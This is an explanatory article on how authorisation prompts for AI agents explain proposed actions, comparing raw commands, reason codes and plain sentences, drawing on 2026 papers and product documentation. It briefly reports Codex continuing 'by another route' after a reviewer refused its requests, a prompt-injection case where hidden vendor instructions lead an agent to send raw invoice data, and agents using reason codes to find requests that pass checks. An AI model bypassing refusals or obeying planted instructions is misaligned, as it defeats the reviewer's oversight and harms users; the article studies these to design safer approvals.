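# Plain language and reason codes in authorisation prompts for AI agents

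## What an authorisation prompt asks, and two ways to explain it

An authorisation prompt pauses an AI agent and asks a person to approve or refuse one proposed action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that joins a large language model to ordinary software so that it can run external tools. A tool might be an airline's booking service, a mail account or a computer's command line. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses the example of a person who types "book a flight". The agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and the traveller's name and date of birth, makes a plan, and calls the tool with those details as arguments. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments.

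Most calls are harmless, and a system that asked about all of them would be unusable, so designers choose which ones need approval. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, the agent may search its own memory freely but needs consent each time it accesses the file system or sends a request to an outside service. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox that limits what it can access, usually to the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval at run time in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. Nothing runs while the question is open, and according to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the pause can last indefinitely.

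The person who answers is the reviewer. The proposed action is the exact tool call or command that will run on approval, arguments included.

### One deletion, shown three ways

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop's build (the step that turns source code into a working program) keeps failing. The agent proposes to delete two folders. One is the shop's build folder, which holds the output of earlier attempts. The other is a cache one level up, where the shop and several other projects store downloaded components for reuse. The developer's rules let the agent delete anything inside its workspace, which is the shop's folder, but require it to ask before deleting anything elsewhere.

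The first version of the prompt shows the raw command:

`rm -rf ./build ../.cache`

A reviewer who reads shell commands learns a lot from this. `rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and everything in them, `-f` suppresses confirmation questions, and the two paths are the targets. But the two dots mean "the folder above this one", so the reviewer can't tell what the second path refers to without knowing where the command will run. In *Cursor IDE terminal approval requests*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, Jack_Williams1 complained that approving commands felt unsafe without seeing the directory. According to the reply, every shell call already included the directory, but the editor didn't display it; a later version did. Even with the directory on screen, the command doesn't show that other projects depend on the cache.

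The second version shows a reason code, a short fixed identifier for the rule or condition that stopped the agent:

`FS-DELETE-OUTSIDE-WORKSPACE`

The reviewer now knows that the action is a deletion and that at least one target lies outside the project, but not which target, how large it is or whose it is. The code leaves out the build folder because deleting it broke no rule. An empty temporary folder and ten years of family photographs would produce the same code. This uniformity is also what makes a code useful, because anyone can look it up, count it or search a log for it.

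Some real products have rules similar to the one behind the invented code. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists file edits outside the permitted folders among the requests that would ordinarily wait for a person's approval. In the "accept edits" mode that Anthropic documents for its coding agent, Claude Code, `rm` normally runs without a prompt on paths inside the working directory but is not automatically approved on paths outside it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) lists codes, each with a fixed meaning and a default outcome. `resource_id_mismatch` means that the agent's explanation and its call refer to different resources, and the default is to deny. `high_uncertainty` means that the agent has declared an ambiguity it could not resolve, and the default is review. The agent software that Docker documents uses coarser labels, sorting calls into safe, destructive and unknown,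 with `rm -rf` as its example of a destructive command.

The third version is a plain-language explanation, a sentence that a reader without technical training can understand at first reading:

"This will permanently delete the shop's build folder and a cache folder that your other projects also use."

This sentence is also a consequence statement, because it describes what the action will change. It includes the fact most likely to change the answer, the sharing, which was in neither the command nor the code. It omits the exact paths, the agent's purpose and the rule that caused the pause. It is also slightly alarming. "Permanently delete" is accurate about the files but may mislead about the damage, because a cache usually refills itself, though this takes some time.

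The command is also what will run, while the sentence only tells the reviewer about it. Somebody or something had to discover that other projects use the cache and write that down correctly, which is quite a different process from the one that produces codes. An error in the command deletes the wrong folder, but an error in the sentence changes only what the reviewer believes about the deletion.

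### What it does, what it is for, and why the agent had to ask

Prompts often have a line headed "reason", which can answer at least three questions a reviewer may have: what the action does, what the rationale (the stated purpose) for the request is, and why this call needs permission when the last twenty did not. Each answer can be a code or a sentence, as these invented entries for the deletion show.

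| Question | As a code | As a plain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the action do? | `FS-DELETE-RECURSIVE` | "This deletes two folders and everything in them." |
| Why does the agent propose it? | `TASK-REPAIR-BUILD` | "Out-of-date files in these folders may be causing the build to fail." |
| Why does it need permission? | `FS-DELETE-OUTSIDE-WORKSPACE` | "One of the folders lies outside this project." |

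A thread on the Cursor forum shows the confusion that results when a prompt doesn't separate the three. In *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, the user king liked that Cursor had begun to show a reason before running terminal commands, but disliked the reasons it gave. When the agent tried to check the load on a server, the line read "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50". An allowlist is a list of commands that may run without a prompt, and `top` shows what a computer is running. The user proposed "Checking server load as you requested" instead. The reply explained that the "reason" was for requesting permission, not for running the command, and that a description of the command already appeared at the top of the tool call. It added that the same line had confused people in another thread.

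Both sides had a point, because the allowlist message was accurate but did not give king the explanation requested. King had also asked for two different things, first a reason that described what the command was doing and, a few lines later, a short account of why the AI was running it. The request combined a complaint about jargon with one about content. If Cursor had replaced the message with "You have not approved this command in advance", anyone could have read it, but the user would still not have learned that the agent was checking server load. Anthropic's documentation has a real message of this kind, "Your organization requires approval for this tool", which is in plain English but does not describe the action.

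If a test compares a code that gives the rule with a sentence that gives the consequence, the sentence might do better because it is easier to read or because it gives a different fact. Only a test in which both give the same information can separate these two causes.

In another Cursor thread, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user asked for a button that would break a command down into the programs it runs, their arguments, the order of steps, the intent and the expected outcome. That list covers what the action does and what it is for, but not why the agent paused. The reply confirmed that the approval card showed only why the agent had paused, and agreed that the card did not help with long chained commands. A reviewer also cannot safely treat a permission line as a rough description of the action. In *Strange request for allow list '--'. This is not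 the command*, Cursor prompted a user to allow something called "--" because it had incorrectly parsed a punctuation marker as a program's name and missed `terraform`, the program that would run.

Of the three answers, the practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describe weighing mostly effect and purpose, and hardly mention the name of the rule. The paper reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some said they check particular parts, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% the command or title. Requests that did not fit the task were less likely to be approved by 67.3%. For deletion, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission than for other requests, and 23.4% would never grant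 it. One interviewee's response to a deletion request was "why do you want to delete this?", and even with a good answer that person preferred to do the deleting by hand. All of this is self-reported by people who volunteered for a study about permissions, so the share who really read carefully is probably lower.

### Three things that go by the name of "decision"

The "decision" that an explanation should match can mean at least three things in this setting, and an explanation can match one but not the others.

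The policy verdict is the result of the machine's rule check: allow, deny or ask a person. It depends on how somebody wrote and ordered the rules, so the same command can get different verdicts even though it is equally dangerous each time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. Docker checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose the developer in the example had written one rule that allows deletions in the cache and another that asks about every deletion. Claude Code would ask a person about a deletion in the cache, while Docker would allow it. In the "don't ask" mode that Anthropic provides for agents running unattended, Claude Code would deny the deletion, as it does any command that would otherwise produce a prompt.

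The word "ask" is ambiguous. Michael and Roesner separate systems that have the user judge whether an action complies with the policy from systems that detect a violation themselves and then escalate it. In the second kind, the user is deciding whether to grant an exception. A reason code is useful mainly there, because the system has a specific finding to report. Where the policy is to ask every time, the code can add little beyond that fact.

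A reviewer's answer to a prompt can be hasty or narrower than the reviewer intends. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues of approving requests without much thought because of a rush to deliver. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Someone who refuses `rm -rf ./build ../.cache` may mean "do not run this command" or "leave the cache alone", but a yes-or-no prompt records the same answer for both.

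Neither the rules nor the user's click can settle whether the action is in fact safe. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can judge an instruction such as "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" from its form, because the answer depends on how the user's project works. The same is true of the invented deletion. If a colleague's build is reading from the cache at that moment, the deletion may break it, but an hour later it may only cause a slow download. The command, the reason code and the verdict are the same both times. It also matters whether an action can be undone, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can do so.

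An action can satisfy every rule and still be what the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. A prompt could describe this step truthfully, in a reason code or in plain English, and the reviewer would have no reason to refuse. The reviewer lacks the user's original restriction and the history of the file, and Hossain and colleagues argue that conventional prompts supply neither.

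### Better answers, and merely different ones

This raises two questions about wording. The practical one is whether the code, the sentence or both together best help people decide well and quickly. Speed matters because each prompt interrupts someone's work. Two rates measure how well reviewers decide: the unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals they approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, permitted proposals they approve. Both are needed, as Hossain and colleagues note, because a prompt that made people refuse everything would have a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero.

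The other question is whether there is a wording effect, meaning a change in reviewers' answers that the text alone causes while the proposed action and the policy verdict stay the same. "Clear cached files from two folders" and "Permanently delete two folders, one of which other projects use" are both true of the invented command, and more people might well approve the first. But only the second mentions that other projects use one of the folders, so a difference in approvals could come from reviewers knowing more. A stricter test gives both sentences the same facts and changes only the tone, using "clear" in one and "permanently delete" in the other. If approvals still change, and change as much for harmless deletions as for harmful ones, the wording has made reviewers more or less willing to approve without making them better at telling the two kinds of deletion apart.

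## From policy verdict to code to sentence

The text of an authorisation prompt is written after the system has settled on the proposed action and decided that a person must approve it, so changing the wording cannot change either decision.

### Seven steps, followed through one deletion

The steps below show the complete process for the invented deletion from the previous section, `rm -rf ./build ../.cache`. Products merge or skip some of these steps.

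1. The system records the exact action. Besides the command, the record needs the working directory or the full path of each target.
2. The system checks the record against the policy. The build folder passes, but the cache lies outside the workspace.
3. The check returns the policy verdict, "ask", and the reason code `FS-DELETE-OUTSIDE-WORKSPACE`.
4. A template or a language model writes the text. It needs at least the record and the code. Mentioning that other projects use the cache takes a further lookup.
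5. The reviewer approves or refuses. Some products also offer "always allow" or a box for a comment.
6. After an approval, the system executes the recorded action.
7. The system logs the action, the verdict, the code and the answer, and ideally the text too.

Several designs check the policy again after a reviewer answers and before the action runs. The reviewer may take days, and by then `../.cache` could be a link to another folder. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, an approval starts a new decision, in which the system reloads the current facts and recomputes the verdict. Similarly, in a June 2026 OpenID Foundation document on access requests, an approval "does not itself permit access". The software guarding the resource normally has to request a fresh evaluation and receive an "allow" first.

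Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter recheck in *Authorization Closure Graph*. Their system keeps a version number for every fact the check used, such as the current price of a flight. If the price changes after the user approves, the system withholds the booking. They tested this on simulated customer-service tasks, whereas the tests in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* stopped at drafts awaiting approval, before the second check.

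Logging determines what anyone can find out later about the wording. The audit record in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* holds the verdict, the codes and the facts behind them, and leaves out free-text summaries, which might contain private or hostile content. An investigator could use such a record to rerun the rule check, but not to learn which sentence the reviewer had read or whether approvals rose after someone rewrote it.

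### What a reason code reports

The codes in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* come from comparing two accounts of the same action. With each call, the agent submits a structured explanation whose fields include the tool, operation, resources, any limit on the number of records, destination and risk level. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, such as the user's recorded request and the current policy. A contradiction on an important fact leads to "deny". Uncertainty, an understated risk or a missing fact leads to "review", the paper's word for asking a person. Only a complete match on an action that isn't high-risk leads to "allow".

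The server then combines this result with the ordinary permission check and with a separate control on the action's effects:

final verdict = strictest of (permission check, explanation check, effect control), where allow < review < deny

Because the strictest result wins, a good explanation can never win permission for an action that the other two checks would stop.

The table shows some of the codes. The right-hand column is an invented translation of the paper's definitions.

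| Reason code | Default | In plain language |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_mismatch` | Deny | "The agent described one tool but tried to use another." |
| `payload_outside_intent` | Deny | "This goes beyond what you asked for." |
| `stale_evidence` | Deny | "The agent relied on records that are now out of date." |
| `untrusted_dependency_omitted` | Deny | "The agent did not declare an untrusted source that matters to this request." |
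| `risk_understatement` | Review | "The agent rated this as less risky than the system does." |
| `high_risk_review` | Review | "Actions of this kind always need a separate review." |
| `authoritative_intent_destination_unavailable` | Review | "The system could not confirm which destination your request allows." |

The full profile has 21 codes that deny by default and 28 that send the action to review. A reviewer would rarely see the codes for the most serious conflicts, because the system refuses those actions without asking a reviewer. Of the 28 review codes, 16 mean only that the server could not obtain a fact it needed. A prompt that showed "This action may be dangerous" for all 28 would give the wrong reason for stopping the agent for most of them.

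One verdict can also carry several codes. An export might be high-risk, lack a stated destination and have an incomplete policy reference, but a prompt with room for one line can show only one of these reasons. Somebody must decide which reason takes priority, and that choice affects the reader even if every code is translated perfectly.

Codes that name a rule have a different weakness. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a machine-readable file that sets out what a deployed agent may do. Each rule has an identifier, a condition and an effect, which is allow, deny or require escalation. In the banking example, the rule `AR-PAY-ESCALATE-HIGHRISK` sends a payment to a supervisor if any one of five conditions holds:

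- the risk score is 0.70 or more
- the payment is the first to this payee and is for 1,000 or more
- the trust score of the customer's device is below 0.5
- there is a mismatch of location
- screening of the payee gives a borderline score, from 0.6 up to 0.8

The rule's name translates most directly as "This is a high-risk payment". For a first payment of 1,000 to a plumber, with a low risk score and nothing else unusual, that sentence would alarm the supervisor and hide the actual reason. "This is the first payment to this payee, and it is for 1,000 or more" would be accurate, but the software can't write it from the rule's name alone, because the name doesn't show which of the five conditions held. The card logs the rule's identifier and several of the values behind it, including the amount and the device score, so the software could often identify the condition from those.

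Sometimes no specific rule explains why the system is asking for permission. A payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee, with a low risk score and no other warning signs, matches none of the three payment rules that Mavračić lists. If the system asks by default, the only true answer to "why does this need permission?" is that no rule covers it. Cursor's "Not in allowlist" was this kind of reason.

### One reason for the administrator and another for the user

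The person who maintains the rules needs the exact code, but the person answering a prompt may have no use for it. *Authorization API 1.0* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) shows one way to serve both. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale edited this January 2026 document for AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation working group on authorisation. The specification standardises the messages between the software that checks the rules and the software that enforces the result.

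A response must contain a decision and may contain a "context" with further information. In one example of a refused request, the context's `reason_admin` field contains "Request failed policy C076E82F", and its `reason_user` field contains "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". The specification marks this example as non-normative, meaning that it illustrates a possible use but is not a requirement, and a product can conform to the standard without giving any reason.

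The example also shows that a plain sentence can contain little information. The user's version is easy to read but omits which privilege is missing and what the request would have done. The administrator can at least look up the policy. The user also sees the message after the request has failed, whereas a reviewer still has to decide and needs to know about the action.

An AuthZEN decision is either true or false, with no value for "ask". When the user needs to do something more, the response can return false and put the missing requirement in the context. Another example in the specification does this to request a stronger form of login. An agent product could signal "ask a person" in the same way, but both pieces of software would have to agree on the convention, because the specification leaves the meaning of the context to implementers.

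American lenders have turned codes into sentences for refused applicants for decades. A credit-scoring system returns short codes for the factors that most reduced the score, and the lender sends the applicant a sentence for each, such as one saying that balances are too high relative to credit limits. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. By that test, Anthropic's "Your organization requires approval for this tool" would be too vague.

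The regulator's guidance is less settled than the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the requirement applies to complex algorithms, but it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Anyone relying on one of these circulars should first check whether it is still in effect.

The parallel is limited because the applicant reads the reason after the lender has decided, and replying to the letter neither completes nor cancels that decision. A specific reason helps the applicant correct an error or apply again. In an authorisation prompt, the reader's answer is part of the decision, so a misleading sentence can do harm immediately.

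### Who writes the sentence

A fixed template, a separate language model or the acting agent can produce the prompt text. They draw on different information and allow different guarantees about the result.

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "This will permanently delete [full paths]", which ordinary software fills from the recorded action. The same record always produces the same sentence, and a developer can test the template before any reviewer sees it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two requirements for templates. Trusted software must compute everything on the approval card from the recorded call, except for the agent's own explanation, which appears in one box labelled as untrusted. Two different actions must also never produce the same card. "This will delete two folders" fails the second requirement because it fits any two folders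 on the machine.

The guarantee covers only what the template's author thought to include. A template can state a consequence if somebody has written a rule for calculating it. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate. The traveller would lose the remaining $152, so their system calculates that loss and asks for separate approval of it. In tests on 50 simulated airline tasks with each of three models, removing the separate approval raised the number of tasks with at least one unsafe action from 0 to 2, from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 7. A language model played the customer, so these figures don't show how people would respond to a sentence stating the loss, but they do suggest that approval of a payment is a poor substitute for separate approval of the loss it causes.

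This approach suits booking a flight because a developer can list the possible operations and their effects in advance, but it often doesn't suit shell commands. If an agent proposes `python fix.py`, a template can produce the accurate sentence "This runs the program fix.py", which is hardly more useful than the command. Explaining what the program would do requires reading its code.

A separate model can take the recorded action, open the script and describe a chain of commands that no template anticipated. Because it did not plan the action, it may also detect something the agent missed. But separation doesn't guarantee an accurate description, since the second model can misinterpret the script too. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* says that a separate model may catch more errors in practice, but excludes it from the design's core guarantee unless fixed rules constrain its output. Such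 a rule could reject a sentence that omits one of the recorded paths, but it would be much harder to write one that rejects "these files are no longer needed" when somebody does need them.

The acting agent knows the task, so it is the obvious source for a rationale such as "Out-of-date files may be causing the build to fail", which a reader couldn't infer from `rm -rf ./build ../.cache` alone. But its errors are also the hardest to catch. If the agent wrongly believes that only the web shop uses the cache, that belief leads it both to propose the unwise command and to write a reassuring sentence about it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* calls this correlated failure, and cites earlier research in which the reasons models gave left out factors that had influenced their answers.

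Requiring the agent to give a reason does little on its own. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* compares four versions of its check on 96 invented cases, each containing a contradiction that should lead to a denial.

| What the check required | Contradictory cases allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any non-empty justification | 60 |
| A correctly structured explanation | 55 |
| An explanation that matches the call | 35 |
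| A match with the call, the user's request, the policy and other current facts | 0 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same team wrote the rules and the cases. The first row is more informative. This version stopped 36 cases because their tools were high-risk and always went to review, and the justification had no effect.

Even in the full version, the server checks the structured fields of the agent's explanation but never compares the short free-text summary, written for human operators, with the facts. The server also does not rely on `toolReasonCode`, a field the agent fills in. In the paper's example, its value is `tool.effect_matches_intent`, which looks like the output of a rule check but is the agent's own claim, so it deserves no more trust than the same claim written as a sentence.

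This explains why several designs from 2026 build the main text from the recorded action. The system will execute that record, so a description computed from it can't refer to a different call. Kodathala and colleagues do this with their card, and Wang, Wang and colleagues show the fixed action together with its calculated consequences. Hossain and colleagues also tie the review to the exact action and want every claim in it to be checkable. However, the template may still be badly written, the record may lack a relevant fact, and the agent still has to supply the purpose. A labelled box for the agent's words is a sensible compromise, provided that reviewers notice the label. The next section discusses measuring how often generated descriptions are wrong in practice.

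### When a change of wording can change what runs

Let *a* be the proposed action, *s* the state of the files, accounts or other things it affects, and *p* the policy. The rule check gives

v = π(a, s, p),

where v is allow, deny or ask. It also gives a reason code, c. The writer turns the action and the code into a text, t = r(a, c), and the reviewer's answer to that text is h(t), either approve or refuse. The action runs if

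v = allow, or v = ask and h(t) = approve.

Suppose a designer replaces the wording r with r′ and changes nothing else. The verdict π(a, s, p) does not depend on the text, so it stays the same. If the verdict is allow, the action runs without anyone reading the text. If it is deny, the action does not run. If it is ask, the outcome changes exactly when h(t) and h(t′) differ.

Over many proposals, if q is the share that get the verdict "ask", then

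change in the share that run = q × (approval rate with the new wording − approval rate with the old).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and the policy sends 50 of them to a reviewer, 5 of which are unsafe. A new wording raises the approval rate by 20 percentage points for both safe and unsafe proposals. On average, 9 more legitimate actions and 1 more unsafe action will run, and the other 950 calls are unaffected. The wording has a larger effect when the policy leaves more decisions to people. If the policy sent 400 calls to the reviewer, with the same proportion unsafe, the new wording would let through 72 more legitimate actions and 8 more unsafe ones. The formula does not include the severity of the harm, which determines whether 9 more legitimate actions justify 1 more unsafe one.

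The result depends on the rule check finishing before the text is written. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution*, the check uses part of the agent's explanation. If the agent declares high uncertainty, a call that would otherwise be allowed goes to review. Changing the structured explanation can therefore change the verdict, though only towards more caution. Rewriting the free-text summary can't change the verdict.

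Most prompts for coding agents show reviewers the raw command as well as the sentence, so h depends on both the action and the text. A programmer who reads `rm -rf` and ignores everything else will give the same answer whatever the sentence is. In a system that repeats the policy check after approval, the reviewer's "approve" is necessary but not sufficient. In the design of Wang, Wang and colleagues, users may raise a price limit that they set themselves but cannot approve an exception to a business prohibition, however the prompt is worded.

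### Answers that affect later requests

The derivation treats each request on its own, and real prompts can have effects beyond the request they describe. One route is the "always allow" button. After such an answer, the system adds a rule, so that the next request meets a new policy:

p_next = update(p, a, answer), and v_next = π(a_next, s_next, p_next).

The wording of the first prompt can now change a later verdict from "ask" to "allow". The later action then runs without a prompt, and the log records it as an ordinary permitted call.

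Michael and Roesner found two research systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that treat users' decisions as policy updates and apply them to later requests. A third, Prudentia, asks again on every query. Among commercial products, when they tested ChatGPT's chat mode in May and June 2026, it asked for explicit approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, and they found no way to approve in advance. When each action needs its own approval, a misleading sentence affects one action at a time, but users have to answer many more questions.

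The scope of a standing approval depends on the rule the system writes. In the invented deletion example, "Always allow" could cover that exact command, any deletion in the cache folder, or every use of `rm`. The button's label is therefore part of the wording, and perhaps the most consequential part, because it may authorise hundreds of deletions when the sentence describes only one. Cursor's offer to allow "--" shows how badly the label and the rule can fail to identify what the user means to permit.

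Standing approvals can be narrower. In Wang and colleagues' graph, a user's approval of a higher price for one passenger's flight does not apply to the other passenger's. Approval of a calculated loss covers only the current amount and lapses if the amount changes. A persuasive sentence can still lead the user to approve the current loss, but that approval won't cover a larger one.

The other route runs through refusals. When a reviewer or a rule stops an action, the agent usually receives a message about it and then decides what to try next:

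a_next = agent(history, refusal message).

An agent that tries to delete a shared cache and receives only "Permission denied" may try another command that deletes it, much as Codex continued by another route in the case that Salerno and colleagues report. "Do not delete the cache, because other projects use it" at least identifies what to leave alone. The wording can therefore influence what eventually runs after any verdict that stops the agent, even when the verdict is deny and no reviewer sees a prompt.

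*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* recommends giving the model less detail about a refusal than the audit log contains, because an agent, or an attacker influencing it, could use precise reason codes to find a version of the request that passes. The reviewer, the administrator and the agent may therefore each need a different explanation of the same verdict.

The paper also includes a small test of how models respond to such feedback, which seems to have made little difference. Models from four families wrote structured explanations for 12 invented tasks, twice each, then received feedback from the checker and had one chance to revise. Of the 96 pairs of attempts, 63 produced the intended verdict both before and after the feedback, 22 did so neither time, 3 did so only after it and 8 only before it. The total therefore fell from 71 to 66. Failed connections explain most of that drop. DeepSeek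 V4 Flash accounts for 4 of the 5 lost, and every reply that arrived from it led to the intended verdict in both rounds.

Some of the paper's tasks contained an action that exceeded what the user had asked for, such as a larger amount or a different destination. No revision of the explanation could justify it, so the intended verdict was "deny". Of 32 attempts after feedback, none led to "allow", but 15 led to "review". When the paper's later version of the checker processed the saved explanations, 6 still led to "review". The checker sends incomplete explanations and failed connections to review unless it can establish a contradiction. This default is cautious, but some proposals that the rules should have refused will reach a person, whose answer may then depend on the sentence in the prompt.

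## Does the sentence match the decision?

When a decision follows written rules, researchers can test a sentence about it without showing the sentence to anyone. They change the facts the sentence cites, run the rules again and see whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, the sentence fails the test, even if it is entirely true.

### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone requires a denial. The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application and wrote an explanation for the denial. It gave the excess assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation, but left out the home.

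| Net assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Yes | Deny |
| Under the limit | Yes | Deny |
| Over the limit | No | Deny |
| Under the limit | No | Allow |

The family starts in the first row. If it follows the explanation and brings its assets under the limit, it moves to the second row and is denied again. Only changing both facts would help.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. Let *x* be the facts of a case and D(*x*) the decision. Let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites and *G* the facts that define the request itself, such as which grant a student wants. Changing *G* would mean asking for something else, so the facts available for change are Δ = *C* without *G*. The explanation is recourse-valid if

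there is a case *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ, with D(*y*) = allow.

For the family, *G* is empty and Δ contains only the assets. Every *y* still includes the home, so every D(*y*) is a denial. In general, an explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the denial. A single reason is enough when it shares a fact with each of the others. In one policy Arunkumar tested, a sample for a code-hosting site, all the reasons involve the user's role, so any one of them includes a fact that could resolve the rest.

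### How often models leave the requester stuck

Arunkumar tested seven sets of rules. Two came from Cedar, a language for access rules, and two from Gatekeeper, which admits or rejects programs on a computing cluster. The other three covered food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In six of the seven sets, no single correct reason was enough for 95% to 100% of the denials with two or more independent reasons. Every possible combination of facts was counted equally, so these percentages don't measure how often real applicants are in this position.

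Twenty language models then explained denials from a sample of 420. Half of the denials had several reasons, and the larger models explained only those. The standard prompt contained the policy, the request, the decision and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and the rules determined whether changing those facts could help. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict as the extracting model on 95% of them.

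For the denials with several reasons, the models gave a reason confirmed by the policy's own record in 74% to 97% of explanations, and valid recourse in 23% to 99%. Gemma-3-12B gave a confirmed reason in 88% of explanations but valid recourse in only 23%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the five commercial models tested, both gave valid recourse in 99%. Scores fell as the number of independent reasons rose, as the table shows.

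| Independent reasons | 11 small open models, standard prompt | Same models, asked for every rule | 4 open models reasoning before they answer | 5 commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The strongest models therefore rarely fail on the easy cases, and a product that uses one carries less risk than a product that runs a small model on the user's machine. But even the commercial models failed on about one in six denials with four or more reasons.

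Adding an instruction to the prompt to name every rule that caused the denial raised the score of every open model that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. They usually proposed a specific change, but only 17% to 21% of their explanations proposed one that would have turned the denial into an approval. Asking models to write for the requester instead of an auditor helped mainly because they then wrote more. It had little effect when Arunkumar kept the four-sentence limit.

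A team that asks another model whether its explanations are true will probably miss the problem. Three model judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a correctness rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Arunkumar tested how well these ratings separated valid explanations from invalid ones, using a score that is roughly the chance that a valid explanation is rated higher than an invalid one. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the judges scored 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

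A smaller test used an invented gateway for AI agents' tool calls. The gateway checks eight blocking rules in order, and the first match decides. Across 100 calls, each blocked for several reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at least one valid reason in 99% of explanations but recourse in 75%. Reversing the order of the rules in the prompt raised the recourse figure from 71% to 87% without changing any decision. Five open models gave the reason for the deciding rule in only 36% to 59% of explanations. With such a system, the log could contain the code for one rule while the sentence described another that also applied.

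All of this concerns requests that the rules have already refused. After a refusal, the agent is in much the same position as the family, because it can fix the one problem given in the message and then run into the next. A missing reason does different harm in an authorisation prompt, where the reviewer can approve an action however many rules stopped it. Suppose the developer in the invented deletion adds a second rule that requires approval before any deletion from a cache that another build is reading. The prompt gives only one reason, that one folder lies outside the project. The developer already knows this, considers it harmless and approves, and the other build breaks.

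### Checking the agent's account against the server's records

Arunkumar's models explained what a rule had done. An agent that requests permission also describes its own action, and *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* tests that description against facts held on a server. For a numerical limit, the check requires

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent declares ≤ amount the user's request permits.

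If a user permits an export of up to 50 records, the description passes when the agent declares 30 and the call exports 20. It fails if the call exports 40, because the agent has understated the action, or if the agent declares 80, because that exceeds the request. Likewise, the exported columns must be among those the agent declared, and the declared columns must be among those the user permitted. If the server cannot find the user's limit, the result never counts as a match.

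The main test had 136 invented scenarios, 17 versions of each of eight tasks. The full check denied the 96 contradictions reported in the previous section, sent all 32 cases with milder problems to review, and gave the intended verdict on the 8 accurate descriptions.

A second test is more relevant to reviewers because it counted how many of 48 contradictory proposals would become drafts awaiting approval. All 48 did when any non-empty justification was enough. Requiring a correctly structured explanation let 44 through, and requiring one that matched the call let 28 through. The full check stopped all 48 and let 16 proposals with milder problems and 4 accurate ones go ahead as drafts.

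The paper also used 12 attack proposals adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. None would have run without review under any version of the check, because the banking tools involved always require it. The full check changed the verdict from review to deny for all 12. This removes 12 prompts that a person might have approved by mistake, although it does not make the rules stricter about what may run without review.

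None of these tests included human reviewers or explanations that agents wrote in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence about either. Both authors are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains the public software design that the check plugs into, and the paper discloses this as a potential competing interest.

The check also depends on the server having correct facts. If the server holds the wrong limit, the check can reject an accurate description or accept an inaccurate one. It also cannot detect harmful code inside a permitted tool or effects that bypass the gateway. For example, an agent might truthfully declare that it will run the project's clean-up program, as the user asked, but that program might delete the source code.

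### Describing a command by its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two projects in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half of the command runs the instructions listed under "clean" in a file called the Makefile. In one project, those instructions delete only the build folder, but in the other they delete the source code and the project's history. Because the request and the command are the same in both projects, a sentence based only on them can't be right for both.

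Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
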